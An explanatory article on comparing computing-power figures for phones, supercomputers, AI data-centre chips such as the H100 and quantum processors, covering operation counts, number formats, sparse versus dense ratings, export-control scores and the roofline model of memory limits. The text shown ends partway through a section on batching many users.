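# Comparing the Computing Power of Phones, Supercomputers, AI Data Centres and Quantum Computers

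## What a comparison of computing power compares

Computing power is the rate at which a machine does elementary calculations, usually stated in operations per second. Because this unit looks the same for every machine, journalists, companies and policy analysts use it to compare phones with old supercomputers, AI data centres with national laboratories, and quantum processors with ordinary computers.

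BGR's *How Does An '80s Supercomputer Compare To A Modern iPhone?* is a typical comparison. It puts the iPhone 17 at 2,073 gigaflops, about 2 trillion operations per second, and the Cray-2, reputedly the fastest computer of 1985, at 1.9 gigaflops, which makes the phone "over 1,091 times more powerful". Claims about quantum computers tend to be expressed as the number of years a supercomputer would need for the same computation. Google's *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip* reports that the company's processor finished in under five minutes a computation that would take one of the fastest supercomputers 10 septillion (10^25) years. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 seconds on an IBM chip with more than a century on Frontier, an American supercomputer.

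Each of these claims leaves out what the machine is faster at. Both quantum results are for random circuit sampling, which means producing outputs of a randomly chosen quantum circuit. Researchers use the task because it is very hard for ordinary computers, and Google states that it "has no known real-world applications". Fortune (2024) described it as "a complex computation", which a reader could easily take for something useful.

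The phone claims are inconsistent. Adobe's *Fast-forward* (2022) credited the iPhone 12 with the power of about 5,000 Cray-2s, roughly five times BGR's figure for the newer iPhone 17. Adobe's figure is based on 11 trillion operations per second, the speed Apple advertised for the iPhone 12's neural processor, a part of the chip that does simple arithmetic on short numbers. BGR's figure comes from a different kind of count.

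### Operations, amounts and speeds

An operation is one elementary calculation, usually the addition or multiplication of two numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an operation on numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation, as a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point.

Sources differ even on what counts as an operation. The textbook extract *MFLOPS as a Performance Metric* includes subtraction and division. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the organisation that ranks the world's supercomputers, counts only additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers. Netlib, an online library of numerical software, counts a division or a square root as four operations and a logarithm as eight. Computers also differ in what they can do in one operation. The Cray-2 had no division instruction and needed several operations to divide,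 while a Motorola maths chip, the 68882, could work out a sine in a single operation. These differences matter little for AI, because nearly all of the work is addition and multiplication, but the length of the numbers matters a great deal.

A FLOP is an amount of work and FLOP/s is a speed, as a kilometre is a distance and a kilometre per hour is a speed. The usual spelling blurs the two. Many writers use "FLOPs" for operations per second, as *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook that Google DeepMind published in 2025, points out before settling on "FLOPs/s" for the speed. The distinction matters because the two quantities together give a time:

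time = operations needed ÷ operations per second

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives the speed of an H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI data centres, as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a job of a trillion operations takes about a thousandth of a second. The estimate of a century on Frontier also comes from dividing the number of operations by the speed. Sedrakyan and colleagues estimate that the sampling task takes 1.2 × 10^27 operations and assume that Frontier would sustain 20% of its peak of 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which gives about 3.6 billion seconds, or 110 years. Nobody ran the job on Frontier. The number of operations is based on the best classical method they could find, and a better method would shorten the estimated time.

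Makers advertise the speed of neural processors in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, usually on 8-bit whole numbers. Eleven TOPS is therefore not equivalent to 11 teraFLOP/s, although Adobe treats them as the same.

The prefixes go up in steps of a thousand. The speeds in the table come from BGR, from *All About Rooflines* and, for the Chinese supercomputer LineShine, from TOP500 (2026).

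| Prefix | Operations per second | In words | A machine near this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| giga | 10^9 | a billion | Cray-2, 1.9 gigaFLOP/s |
| tera | 10^12 | a trillion | iPhone 17, about 2.07 teraFLOP/s |
| peta | 10^15 | a quadrillion | one H100, 0.99 petaFLOP/s (16-bit) |
| exa | 10^18 | a quintillion | LineShine, 2.198 exaFLOP/s (64-bit) |
| zetta | 10^21 | a sextillion | none on the TOP500 list; LineShine would have to be about 455 times faster |

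The figures count operations on numbers of different lengths, and some were measured while others were calculated from a specification, so the rows are not a ranking.

### Why neural networks are mostly multiplication

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on a large set of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then makes a new list, in which every entry is a weighted sum of the entries in the old one. The weights of a layer form a grid, or matrix, and computing all the weighted sums is a matrix multiplication.

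Take a layer with two rows of three weights, (2, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 2), and an input list of 5, 2 and 1:

- 2×5 + 1×2 + 3×1 = 15
- 4×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 24

The new list is 15 and 24. Each row took three multiplications and two additions, so the product took ten operations. The standard formula, two times rows times columns, gives twelve because it counts one addition for every multiplication. At realistic sizes the difference is negligible. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, the exact count is 33,550,336 and the formula gives 33,554,432.

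In the example, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so as a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per weight for every token. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token.

Neural networks also perform operations other than matrix multiplication. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) sorts the operations in a transformer, the design behind current language models, into matrix multiplications, normalisations (which rescale a list of numbers) and calculations on one entry at a time. It identifies the matrix multiplications as the most compute-intensive part of training. In *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026), layers made of matrix multiplication also took 99% of the running time of ViT-Base, a transformer that classifies images.

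Designers build networks this way partly because multiplying large grids of numbers takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 takes about 2 billion operations but only 2 million input numbers, so the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in about a thousand operations. Doubling the side of the grids multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* calls this pattern "extremely unusual" and says it is a large part of why matrix multiplication dominates AI.

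The two-per-weight rule fails in two common cases. The first is attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others. Attention multiplies lists that the model has just computed, so the count of weights does not include these multiplications. By the textbook's estimate, they exceed the rest of the training computation only at about 64,000 tokens of text for a large model, but sooner for a small one. The second is the mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, so only those weights should be doubled. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, list Mixtral 8×7B at 46.7 billion weights, of which 12.9 billion are active for any one token.

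### Training a model and running it

During training, software feeds a model text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The prediction takes two operations per weight, as above. Working out the adjustments takes four more, because each matrix multiplication used to make the prediction requires two more of the same size. One finds how the weights contributed to the error, and the other finds how the layer's inputs did, which is needed to adjust the layer before it. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, Patel and Singh get 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

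Running a model, or inference, has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt. All the tokens are already available, so the chip can process them together and use each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens. In the second, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time and can't start a token until the previous one is finished. The chip therefore fetches the weights again for each token and uses them once. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) gives a figure of roughly two operations per weight loaded during decode.

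One chip can therefore be fast at reading a prompt and slow at writing the reply. If arithmetic were the only limit, an H100 could generate a thousand tokens from an 8-billion-weight model in about 16 milliseconds. A single user will never get that speed, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory while writing the reply.

### The machines

A neural processing unit, or NPU, is the part of a phone or laptop chip that does neural network arithmetic using little power. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, was originally designed for drawing images and does a very large number of multiplications at once. The H100 is a GPU. Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs account for roughly 80% of AI chip revenue.

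A supercomputer links thousands of processors so that they can work on one problem, traditionally a scientific simulation. LineShine, in Shenzhen, has 13.8 million processor cores. An AI data centre also links many chips, but these are chosen for training and running neural networks.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits and changes it in steps called gates. Gates and FLOPs are different kinds of operation, and no general formula converts a number of one into a number of the other.

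### Four purposes, four measures

Most people who ask for a comparison of computing power want to know one of four things, none of which they can learn from a single figure for operations per second.

Readers may want to know whether a model will run on a particular machine, and how fast. Whether it runs depends on memory. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 8B occupies 16 gigabytes and the 70B version 140, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes cannot hold even the smaller one without storing its weights at lower precision. The model also needs memory for its working record of the conversation. By Patel and Singh's figures, this record takes about half a gigabyte for the 8B model at 4,000 tokens and would take 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000, more than the weights. The useful measure of speed is tokens per second on that model, with prompt and reply timed separately. An NPU's TOPS figure does not show whether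 the model will fit in memory or how fast it will run.

How long training takes depends on the total number of operations and the speed the machines sustain. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, writes the relation as 6 × weights × tokens = throughput × time, where throughput is what the hardware actually achieves, not the advertised figure. At peak speed, one H100 would take about 200 years to train Llama 3 70B, and ten thousand would take a little over a week if none ever waited for data or for another chip. In practice they do wait, and *All About Rooflines* reports that even a single H100 usually reaches only 80–85% of its peak speed.

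Governments and investors more often ask who owns how much capacity. Answering that requires an inventory that converts different chips to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100s that would have the same speed by some stated measure. The TOP500 list is a poor substitute because it includes only machines whose owners submit results. According to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), most of the big cloud companies do not. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that if they did, LineShine "would not crack the top five". That is one expert's judgement, but LineShine's results give it some support. It came first on the list's main test but fourth on the test that more closely resembles AI work.

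The last purpose is to judge what AI will be able to do. The relevant quantity is the total number of operations used to train a model, though this is only one factor in what the model can do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights and took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth as many weights but took more than twice as many operations. Neither count measures the quality of the training text or the efficiency of the training method, so anyone who wants to know which model is more capable has to test them.

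### The order of checks

The checks below go from the unit to the conclusion. A failure at one step usually makes the later ones pointless.

1. Find out what operation each figure counts, and on numbers of what length. If the two sides differ, convert one of them or drop the ratio.
2. Ask whether arithmetic or memory sets the speed of the task. If memory does, compare memory.
3. Find out whether anybody measured the speed, and on what task. LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on one TOP500 test and 0.022 on another, so "measured" is not enough without the name of the test.
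4. For a quantum claim, identify the task, and then ask how the authors arrived at the time for the classical machine.
5. Only then ask what the comparison implies about AI, if it implies anything.

BGR's comparison falls short on the first check because the Cray-2 worked on 64-bit numbers and the article gives no number length for the phone. The Daily Star's *How your smartphone compares to 1990s supercomputers* falls short on the third. It places a modern phone, at around 2 teraflops, on a par with ASCI Red, an American supercomputer of 1997. ASCI Red's figure comes from solving a large system of equations on the LINPACK benchmark, but the article doesn't identify a test for the phone. A current phone is almost certainly faster than a Cray-2 at any arithmetic its owner could give it, but neither article gives enough information to work out by how much.

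## Identify the operation: number formats, multiply-adds and sparsity

A chip has a different speed for each length of number it can multiply, and its highest and lowest speeds often differ by more than the speeds of two machines being compared. Lux, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened to scientists in November 2026, has four correct published speeds. The highest is about 180 times the lowest, mostly because the numbers being multiplied differ in length. Two counting conventions can raise a figure further. Makers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and some also count multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

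### How each format stores a number

A floating-point format divides its bits into a sign bit, exponent bits that set the number's scale, and fraction bits that hold its digits. More exponent bits give the format a wider range. More fraction bits give it smaller gaps between neighbouring values, so rounding errors are smaller. Integer formats have no exponent and hold only whole numbers.

Binary cannot express 2.3 exactly, just as decimals cannot express a third, so every format rounds it.

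| Format | Sign, exponent, fraction bits | Largest value | Stored value of 2.3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1, 11, 52 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 2.2999999999999998 | under a trillionth of 1% |
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.29999995 | 0.000002% |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 2.30078 | 0.03% |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.29688 | 0.14% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 2.25 | 2.2% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 2.5 | 8.7% |
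| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 13% |
| INT8 | 8 bits, no exponent | 127 | 49 steps, or 2.315 | 0.7% |
| INT4 | 4 bits, no exponent | 7 | 3 steps, or 2.571 | 12% |

The integer rows need a scale, which software sets by finding the largest number in a group and dividing the range into equal steps. Here the largest number is 6, so a step is 6/127 in INT8 and 6/7 in INT4. Software scales FP4 numbers in a similar way, because the format has only 15 different values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

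FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. BF16 has the range of FP32, so it can store 100,000 (as 99,840), which is too large for FP16. But near 2.3, FP16's values are eight times closer together than BF16's. The two FP8 layouts involve the same choice. Nvidia (2022), which built both into the H100, recommends E4M3 for calculations that need more precision and E5M2 for those that need more range. "FP8" on a datasheet can mean either, but the speed is the same.

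### Why shorter numbers are faster

Multiplying two two-digit numbers on paper takes four one-digit multiplications, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. A multiplier circuit works in much the same way, with a small piece of circuitry for each pair of digits and more to add up the results, so its area and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of digits. An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits (the 52 in the table and a leading 1 that the format doesn't store), so a multiplier has to combine 53 × 53, or 2,809, pairs. An FP16 multiplier combines 121 pairs, and one for FP8 in the E4M3 layout combines 16.

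Halving the length of a number format should raise a chip's speed by a factor of between two and four. Multipliers with half the digits take up a quarter of the space, but the wiring that brings numbers to them shrinks only in proportion to the bits. The adders also shrink less than the multipliers, because the H100's FP8 units, for example, add up their products in FP16 or FP32.

Published figures are in this range. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux, lists the speed of each of the machine's AMD MI355X chips as 78 teraFLOP/s in FP64 and 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8. The chip is therefore 64 times faster with an eighth of the bits, or four times faster per halving on average. Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, is 16 times faster in FP16 than in FP64, which is also four times per halving. The gain is smaller below 16 bits. The H100 is only twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16,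 and Lux is only twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

These ratios also depend on the customers a chip is designed for, so one chip's ratio can't be applied to another. A company that expects its customers to train neural networks will give little of the chip to FP64. Discovery, Oak Ridge's planned successor to Lux, is due in 2028 and will use a different AMD chip. AMD advertises that chip as having "full native FP64 precision" for simulation.

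### Which formats people use, and what rounding costs

Oak Ridge labels Lux's speeds by purpose: FP64 for modelling and simulation, FP8 for training AI and FP4 for running it. This fairly summarises the practice that chip makers design for in 2026, but the boundaries are loose. Training software often mixes number lengths. The H100, for instance, can switch between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic from one layer of a network to the next. Phones and laptops mostly run models in INT8 or INT4.

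Simulations need long numbers because each step starts from the result of the last one, so small errors can build up. Near 2.3, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.002 apart. If a program adds 0.0009 to 2.3 in FP16, the result rounds back to 2.3. After a thousand such additions the total should be 3.2, but it is still 2.3. In FP64 the same sum is correct to more than ten digits.

Neural networks tolerate rounding better. Suppose a layer has to add 2.3, 1.1 and 1.7. FP8 (E4M3) rounds these to 2.25, 1.125 and 1.75, each wrong by 2% or 3%. Their sum is 5.125 instead of 5.1, an error of only 0.5%, because two of the numbers rounded up and one rounded down. A real layer adds thousands of products, so errors have more opportunity to cancel. A language model's final output is a ranking of possible next tokens, and a small error will usually leave the same token at the top.

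Short formats cause more trouble in training than in running a model, because the adjustments to the weights are tiny and can vanish, as 0.0009 did. Training software commonly multiplies in a short format but keeps a copy of the weights in a longer one and adds the adjustments to that copy.

The accuracy lost by running a model at lower precision depends on the model, the task and how carefully engineers convert it, so it can only be measured by testing the converted model against the original. Nvidia advertises the H100's shorter formats as "still maintaining accuracy" for language models. *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS*, from the phone-chip maker Qualcomm, estimates that converting a model from FP16 to INT8 can double its speed and that INT4 can raise it further, but does not state the loss in accuracy. Both companies sell the hardware in question. If one machine runs a model in FP4 twice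 as fast as another runs it in FP8, the comparison is incomplete until someone has tested the accuracy of the FP4 version.

### Multiply-adds

Chips normally do a multiplication and the addition that follows it in a single instruction. Some sources count the pair as one operation, but datasheets count it as two, so a chip that does 300 trillion multiply-adds a second is listed as 600 TOPS.

A multiply-add can be counted as one operation or two, as long as the same count is used throughout. Llama 3 8B, for example, needs about 8 billion multiply-adds per token, which is 16 billion operations under the convention used for the H100's peak speed. A reader who mistook the 8 billion for operations would calculate that an H100 at peak speed processes a thousand tokens in 8 milliseconds instead of 16.

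Dividing a paper's figure for one token by the number of weights the model uses for that token shows whether the paper counts operations or multiply-adds. A result near two means operations, and a result near one means multiply-adds. This works for ordinary language models but not for image networks, which use each weight many times, so for those the reader has to rely on the paper's own definition. For hardware, it is safest to assume that the maker counts each multiply-add as two operations, since counting it as one would make the chip look half as fast as a rival's.

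### Skipped zeros

A chip can skip multiplying by a weight of zero because the product is always zero. Some chips use a fixed pattern in which software sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero and the chip multiplies only the other two. The maker then counts all four multiplications when rating the chip. According to Qualcomm, a processor rated at 50 dense TOPS is rated at 100 sparse TOPS under this scheme, although it does no more arithmetic.

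Engineers usually have to create the zeros, normally by removing the smallest weights, and a network that has not been thinned out this way cannot reach the sparse speed. Take the weights 2, 0.1, −3 and 0.2 and the inputs 5, 2, 1 and 4. The full weighted sum is 8, but it falls to 7 when 0.1 and 0.2 are set to zero. The network then needs further training to recover from such errors. Qualcomm warns that the method tends to reduce accuracy and complicates both the hardware and the developer's work, citing its own research that found shortening the numbers generally works better than removing them. Qualcomm normally advertises dense figures, so it has an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic of the doubling is not in dispute.

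The H100's dense and sparse figures are easy to confuse. *FastGRPO* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a paper on speeding up a method of training language models, lists the chip's peak BF16 speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s. Nvidia's product page marks that number with an asterisk, and the footnote on its datasheet reads, "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." The dense figure is therefore about 989 teraFLOP/s. This agrees with the 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in Google DeepMind's textbook and with Nvidia's estimate, when it announced the chip, of 1,000 teraFLOP/s dense and 2,000 sparse.

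Zhang and colleagues compare the H100's sparse speed with the older A100's dense speed of 312, although the A100's sparse figure is 624. Their table therefore makes the H100 look 6.3 times as fast as the A100, when the like-for-like ratio is 3.2. The mistake also doubles the figure they wanted the speeds for, the number of operations a chip can do for each byte it fetches from memory, from 295 to 591 for the H100. Their main results are unaffected, because they found the practical limit by timing a chip.

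Nvidia's specifications, rearranged below, show why the figure 1,979 is easy to misread. Dense matrix speeds for TF32 and for formats of 16 bits or fewer are half the starred figures.

| H100 format | General units | Matrix units, dense | Matrix units, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 67 | none |
| FP32 | 67 | none | none |
| TF32 | none | 495 | 989 |
| FP16 and BF16 | about 120 (2022 estimate) | 989 | 1,979 |
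| FP8 and INT8 | none | 1,979 | 3,958 |

All speeds are in trillions of operations per second. The figures 1,979 and 989 each appear twice, so they are ambiguous unless labelled with both the number format and whether the speed is sparse or dense. For example, 1,979 is both the sparse speed in 16 bits and the dense speed in 8 bits. A chip can also have two speeds in the same format, because it has general-purpose arithmetic units and separate units that only multiply matrices. Neural networks can use the matrix units for nearly all their work, but many scientific programs can't.

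Nvidia's page advertises "one petaflop of throughput for single-precision matrix-multiply operations". Single precision usually means FP32, but this figure is the H100's 989 teraFLOP/s for TF32 with sparsity. TF32 keeps only 10 of FP32's 23 fraction bits, so it rounds like FP16. In true FP32, the H100 reaches 67 teraFLOP/s, about a fifteenth of the advertised speed.

Large round numbers often obscure which operation is being counted. In 2022 Nvidia described a cluster of 256 H100s as supplying "one exaFLOP of FP8 sparse AI compute". In the same year Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first supercomputer to reach an exaFLOP/s in FP64. The 256 H100s peak at about 17 petaFLOP/s in FP64, less than a fiftieth of the speed Frontier achieved. Nvidia labelled its figure, but people tend to drop such labels when they repeat a number.

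### A score that weights speed by length

Export controls need a single number for each chip, whatever formats it supports. The United States uses total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It issued new rules in November 2026, but these left the chips' technical parameters unchanged, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The formula is:

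TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bits per number

The 2 follows the datasheet convention, so in practice one can multiply the advertised speed in TOPS or teraFLOP/s by the number of bits in the format. The bureau counts peak speed on dense matrices, adds up the speeds of all the processing units on the chip and uses the highest score if the formats give different ones. It gives the example of a threshold of 4,800, above which a chip falls into the most tightly controlled class. A chip can reach 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

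For the H100, 989.5 × 16 gives a score of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The 8-bit figure, 1,979 × 8, gives the same score, while the sparse speed would give 31,664. The November 2026 rules provide a way to check which is right. They require a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, or those of certain other countries, remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total. This control took effect on November 19, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit works out to 758 H100s at 15,832 each, or 379 at the sparse speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate of about 750, which is consistent with the lower score.

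TPP is a good way to compare AI chips that perform best in different short formats. It doesn't compare long and short formats fairly, because it weights operations by the number of bits, while the hardware needed for multiplication grows faster than that. In FP64 the H100 would score only 67 × 64, or 4,288. Two chips that cost the same to build could have very different scores if one were designed for simulation and the other for AI.

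The score also leaves out memory speed. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and therefore the same TPP, but it can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, compared with the H100's 3.35. The bureau evidently came to see this as a gap. When it relaxed its policy on sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it capped memory speed at 6.5 terabytes per second as well as capping TPP at 21,000.

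The United States has already abandoned one measure that, like TPP, counted operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that four government departments concluded that the measure "no longer meets national security objectives", partly because it equated machines built from cheap, widely available processors with specialised high-performance ones. Short numbers matter more now, and a score for controlling AI chips could hardly ignore them, but the episode is a reason not to treat TPP as a general measure of computing power.

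### One machine, four speeds

Lux has a little over 4,000 AMD chips, and its published figures differ as follows.

| Figure | Format | Speed | Compared with the measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on HPL | FP64 | 220.79 petaFLOP/s | 1 |
| Peak for simulation | FP64 | 317 petaFLOP/s | 1.4 |
| Peak for AI training | FP8 | 20 exaFLOP/s | 91 |
| Peak for AI inference | FP4 | 40 exaFLOP/s | 181 |

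Only the first row is a measured result. It comes from HPL, which times how long a machine takes to solve a large system of equations in FP64, and it put Lux 14th on the November 2026 TOP500 list (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The other three rows are chip specifications multiplied by the number of chips. At 78 teraFLOP/s per chip, 317 petaFLOP/s corresponds to 4,064 chips, or 508 nodes of eight, which fits Oak Ridge's description of "4,000+ GPUs" in "500+ nodes".

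The factor of 181 breaks down into three steps. Going from measured to peak FP64 speed multiplies the figure by 1.44, going from FP64 to FP8 multiplies it by 63, and going from FP8 to FP4 doubles it. Nearly all of the increase comes from using shorter number formats. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives all three peak figures with their formats, but a headline that gave only one number could call Lux a 0.2-exaFLOP or a 40-exaFLOP machine.

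The choice of number format can reverse a ranking. LineShine, which leads the TOP500, reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on HPL, ten times Lux's result on the same 64-bit test. Dividing Lux's 40 exaFLOP/s by 2.198 would make Lux seem 18 times as fast as LineShine, but that ratio is not a valid comparison because it divides a 4-bit specification by a 64-bit measurement.

Lux and El Capitan are a less obvious case. El Capitan, an American machine, is second on the list with 1.809 exaFLOP/s on HPL, about eight times as fast as Lux. Yet in 2025 Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, said that Lux would have three times the AI performance of El Capitan, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Both can be true, because a machine full of chips designed for short numbers can be much slower than another at FP64 but faster at FP8. But it's not clear how Streiffer got the factor of three. SiliconANGLE put El Capitan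 at 16.7 exaFLOP/s on an AI benchmark. Lux's peak is 1.2 times that in FP8 and 2.4 times that in FP4, but both ratios compare a specification with a test result. Streiffer may have been comparing peak speeds in some other way. Nobody can check the claim without knowing which number format it assumes for each machine and whether each speed is a peak or a test result.

### Converting one figure into another

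The procedure below uses a comparison that is easy to make from Nvidia's own pages. They list a speed of 3,958 for the H100 and 312 for the A100, which seems to make the newer chip 12.7 times as fast.

1. Write down what each figure describes: the number format, whether it counts multiply-adds once or twice, dense or sparse, general or matrix units, peak or measured, and how many chips it covers. Here 3,958 is the H100's sparse FP8 speed and 312 the A100's dense FP16 speed. Both are peak speeds of the matrix units on one chip.
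2. Double any figure that counts multiply-adds once. Nvidia has already doubled both.
3. Turn sparse figures into dense ones, using the maker's footnote. For the H100 this means halving, which gives 1,979 and reduces the ratio to 6.3.
4. Put both machines in the same format by looking up a published speed in that format. The H100's dense FP16 speed is 989, and the ratio falls to 3.2.
5. State the result with its conditions. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak speed on dense 16-bit matrices.

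Nvidia has advertised the H100 as having about six times the compute throughput of the A100, and explained that a factor of two came from moving to FP8. That figure is reasonable for customers who will switch to FP8, but it overstates the gain for anyone who has to stay with 16 bits.

In step 4, calculating the missing speed from the number of bits gives a poor estimate when the two formats differ greatly in length. FP64 numbers are 16 times as long as FP4 numbers, but dividing Lux's FP4 speed by 16 gives 2.5 exaFLOP/s, which is eight times the machine's real FP64 peak. Between FP16 and FP8 on a recent AI chip, doubling or halving is a fair estimate if the chip supports both. If no published speed exists for the format in question, the best option is to compare TPP scores and call the result a comparison of TPP, not of speed.

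Some figures can't be converted because their number format isn't given, as with BGR's figure for the iPhone 17. If it is a 16-bit speed, the phone's 32-bit speed might be half as great. Some chips have no FP64 circuits. Programmers can build 64-bit arithmetic from many shorter operations on these chips, but its speed depends on the program, so it has to be measured.

Converting between formats is also pointless when the task rules one of them out. A climate simulation that needs FP64 gains nothing from Lux's 40 exaFLOP/s, however one adjusts the figure, and a language model that gives noticeably worse answers in FP4 gains little from it. Quantum gates have no number format, so there is nothing to record in step 1.

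## Check whether memory or arithmetic sets the speed

At its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 could do the arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second from a language model with 70 billion weights. But a single user will get at most about 48 tokens a second, because the chip must read nearly all the weights from memory for each new token. The weights fill 70 gigabytes, and the memory delivers only 3.35 terabytes a second. Doubling the number of arithmetic units would not speed up the reply.

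Comparing two chips by their peak speeds in the same number format is therefore fair only for tasks that keep the arithmetic units busy. Checking whether a task does so requires two figures from each chip's datasheet and a rough idea of how often the task reuses the data it fetches.

### The roofline model

Suppose a task needs W operations and moves Q bytes between memory and the arithmetic units, on a chip with peak speed P and memory bandwidth B. The arithmetic alone takes W ÷ P seconds and the transfers alone take Q ÷ B. A chip can fetch the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so in the best case the two overlap completely:

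time = the larger of W ÷ P and Q ÷ B

Dividing the W operations by this time gives the speed:

attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × (W ÷ Q)

W ÷ Q is the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) plots attainable speed against intensity. The line rises at a slope set by the bandwidth, then goes flat at the peak speed, like one side of a roof. A task under the slope is memory-bound, and a task under the flat part is compute-bound.

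The slope meets the flat part at an intensity of P ÷ B, the chip's balance point. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second and 3.35 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, so its balance point is 591 operations per byte. In 16-bit formats it is 295, because the arithmetic is half as fast and the memory speed is the same. Zhang and colleagues got 591 for 16-bit numbers because they used the sparse speed.

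Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of 8-bit numbers takes 2 billion operations and moves about 3 million bytes, including the result. That is 667 operations per byte, just above the H100's balance point, so the chip could in principle run at full speed. Adding the same two grids moves the same 3 million bytes but takes only a million operations, or a third of an operation per byte. Memory therefore limits an H100 to at most about 1.1 trillion of these additions a second, whatever its peak speed.

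Two other errors are easy to make when reading datasheets. Chips with the same name can have different memory speeds. The H100 sold as a plug-in card, for example, has a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second, 40% less than the version above. Nvidia also lists the speed of the links between chips, 900 gigabytes a second, which should not be used in this calculation.

### One user, one token at a time

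When a chip generates a reply for one user, it does only about two operations with each weight it fetches. In 8 bits a weight takes up one byte, so the intensity is 2 operations per byte. That is far below the H100's balance point, so only bandwidth counts:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

For the 70-billion-weight model on an H100, dividing the memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second by 70 billion bytes per token gives 47.9 tokens a second. That takes 6.7 trillion operations a second, about a third of 1% of the chip's peak.

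The formula assumes that the weights fit in the chip's memory. Janapa Reddi (2026), whose planning tool *MLSYS·IM* uses the same formula, points out that this model takes 140 gigabytes with 16-bit weights, while an H100 has 80. With 8-bit weights, the model fits with about 10 gigabytes to spare.

Real systems fall well short of the ceiling. In *How fast can an LLM go?*, Finn compared bounds of this kind with results from InferenceMAX, a public set of benchmarks, and found that most combinations of chip and workload reached 20–50% of the bound. Starting each operation takes time, transfers and arithmetic don't overlap perfectly, and chips rarely achieve the bandwidth on their datasheets. The model is more accurate for single operations than for a whole service. In *KernelSight-LM*, Yao, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a roofline estimate as the baseline for predicting how long individual operations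 take on a type of GPU they had not measured. The estimate was wrong by 22%, and adding a correction learned from other GPUs reduced the error to 12%.

If a reported speed is above the ceiling, the figure often adds up several users or several chips, or the weights are stored in fewer bits than the reader assumed. The system may also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass through its weights. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, the ceiling rises from 48 to 144 tokens a second, before accounting for the time the small model takes.

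### Serving many users

Most services raise the intensity by batching, which means generating the next token for many users in the same pass. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them for every user. If weights were all it had to fetch, 64 users would each get the same speed as a single user.

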